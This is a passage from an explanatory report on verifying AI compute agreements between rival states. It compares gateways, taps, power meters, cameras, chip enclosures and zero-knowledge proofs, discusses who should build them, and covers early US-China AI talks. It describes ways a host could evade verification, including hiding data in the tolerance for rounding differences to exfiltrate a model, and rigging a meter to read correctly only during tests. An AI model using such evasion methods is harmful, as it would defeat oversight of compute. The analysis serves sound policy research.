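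The paper leaves several harder problems to others. The gateway cannot find a hidden data center, and it covers only the wires that run through the gateway itself. Either side might send data by radio or over power lines, so the building would need shielding, filters and inspections. The paper also does not work out how to repeat the computations or how to decide whether they broke the agreement.

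The largest known gap could let a dishonest host smuggle out data. When a computer repeats an AI model's calculation, tiny rounding differences can change the answer, so the check has to tolerate some deviation. The host could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could close most of this gap, and some developers already use it. Without it, the inspecting side might demand extra sensors inside the cluster, where a host has the most reason to refuse them.

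### The designs and the five grounds

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the amount of foreign equipment. The host would use its own computers to prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. Cankaya treats this as a fallback because proving one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 800 seconds of computing on one AI chip. Proving only a sample of the answers would reduce the computing needed. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the inspecting side could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of the answers were false. Proofs for the largest models would take much more computing, and the inspecting side would still need a tap or something similar to know which answers the data center had sent.

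| Design | Spying | Sabotage | Legal compulsion | Limits of inspection | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly vetted tap | Slow if the host limits and checks the output | Low if the tap only receives a copy | Mainly a risk before delivery | Still a serious problem | Low if both sides can build it |
| Gateway | Low over fiber, but radio and power lines need protection | High unless the host builds the warden | Less important, because the host checks the output | Less important for the same reason | Host needs spare hashing processors |
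| Power meter behind a filter | Low | Low if it cannot interrupt the current | Low once installed | Manageable, with few parts | Low |
| Sealed camera | Low if it has a fixed view and the host reviews the pictures | Very low | Mainly a risk before delivery | Manageable with older chips | Moderate |
| Sealed enclosure around an AI chip | High, because all the chip's data passes through | High if it can disable the chip | High if the maker can update it | Still a serious problem | High |
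| Zero-knowledge proof | Very low | None from the proof itself | None if the host uses its own equipment | None if the host uses its own equipment | Very low |

The designs that a host could most easily accept tend to provide weaker evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not what the chip is computing. Zero-knowledge proofs are an exception because they provide strong evidence and are unintrusive, but they are not yet practical for the largest models.

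The same paper argues that states should settle for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because nothing can be completely tamper-proof. This is a reasonable standard for the inspecting side, which can respond when it finds a broken seal. It is less useful to a host, which cannot undo the leak if it discovers that a sensor has leaked a model.

### Who should build the device

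| Builder | Host's main objection | Inspecting side's main objection | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Few, apart from the cost | The device may hide violations | Wardens, re-timing equipment and filters that the inspecting side can test |
| Inspecting side | Spying, sabotage and dependence | Few, if the host cannot tamper with it | Hashing, when the host can check every output |
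| Both together | The other side's engineers may have hidden a flaw | The same | Simple meters, cameras and enclosures |
| Third country | Its government may secretly help the rival | The same | Assembly, testing and storage of spares |

A host-built device is acceptable when inspectors can check its results by other means, as they could with the host's truck scales under START. A power meter that is out of the inspectors' reach for months is riskier, because the host could make it read correctly during tests and too low at other times.

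The opposite arrangement works when the host can check everything the device sends, as with the gateway's hashing processor. But it does not avoid the vendor bans, because the processor is foreign equipment in a domestic data center and its safety depends on the equipment around it. A customs official examining the processor alone would find a foreign chip built to read the data center's traffic.

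Both sides can object to a jointly built device, because each has to trust every chip and every line of code in it. With the gateway, each side needs to trust only its own processors. Joint construction is therefore most useful for devices simple enough to vet thoroughly. For a complex device, the two sides might be able to draw up the design together and then each build its own copy with its own chips.

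Ilhan and colleagues favor neutral third-party authorities for verifying chips. They could keep the spares, choose at random which units go to the laboratory and protect each company's trade secrets. But a neutral country's government can also compel a company or cooperate with one of the rivals. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA secretly owned it, for many years jointly with West German intelligence. A third country's checks are therefore more useful alongside the host's own than in place of them.

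The best arrangement is probably for the host to build whatever its traffic has to pass through and for the inspecting side to build whatever turns that traffic into evidence, with both inspecting the glass and enclosures in between. Each side would then build the part it would most fear leaving to the other. This would require more equipment than a single trusted device, and the boundaries between the parts would need as much testing as the parts.

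### Pilots and the talks between Washington and Beijing

No government is known to have tried any of these sensors in a rival's data center. Cankaya says that the engineering company Amodo Design is working on several of the components, but nobody has announced a complete system. Baker and colleagues want pilot programs first, then attacks by the best available testers, possibly including intelligence agencies, and only then mass production. Funding has been modest so far. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one family of devices and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

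Companies could run a pilot without a treaty. An American company could install a gateway on one server and invite allied specialists to attack it, and a Chinese company could do the same at home. They could then exchange devices and test them on computers that held no secrets. The pilot would show whether the hashes match reliably and how often false alarms occur. It would reveal less about state-level attacks, because an intelligence agency that found a weakness might save it for use against a real data center.

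Official talks seem to be at a much earlier stage. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that a summit in September led to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

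None of these topics requires equipment in the other country's data centers, and there is no clear public sign that the two governments have discussed such equipment. Assessing models before release could eventually raise the issue, if either side wanted proof that the model in use was the one it had assessed. But a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.
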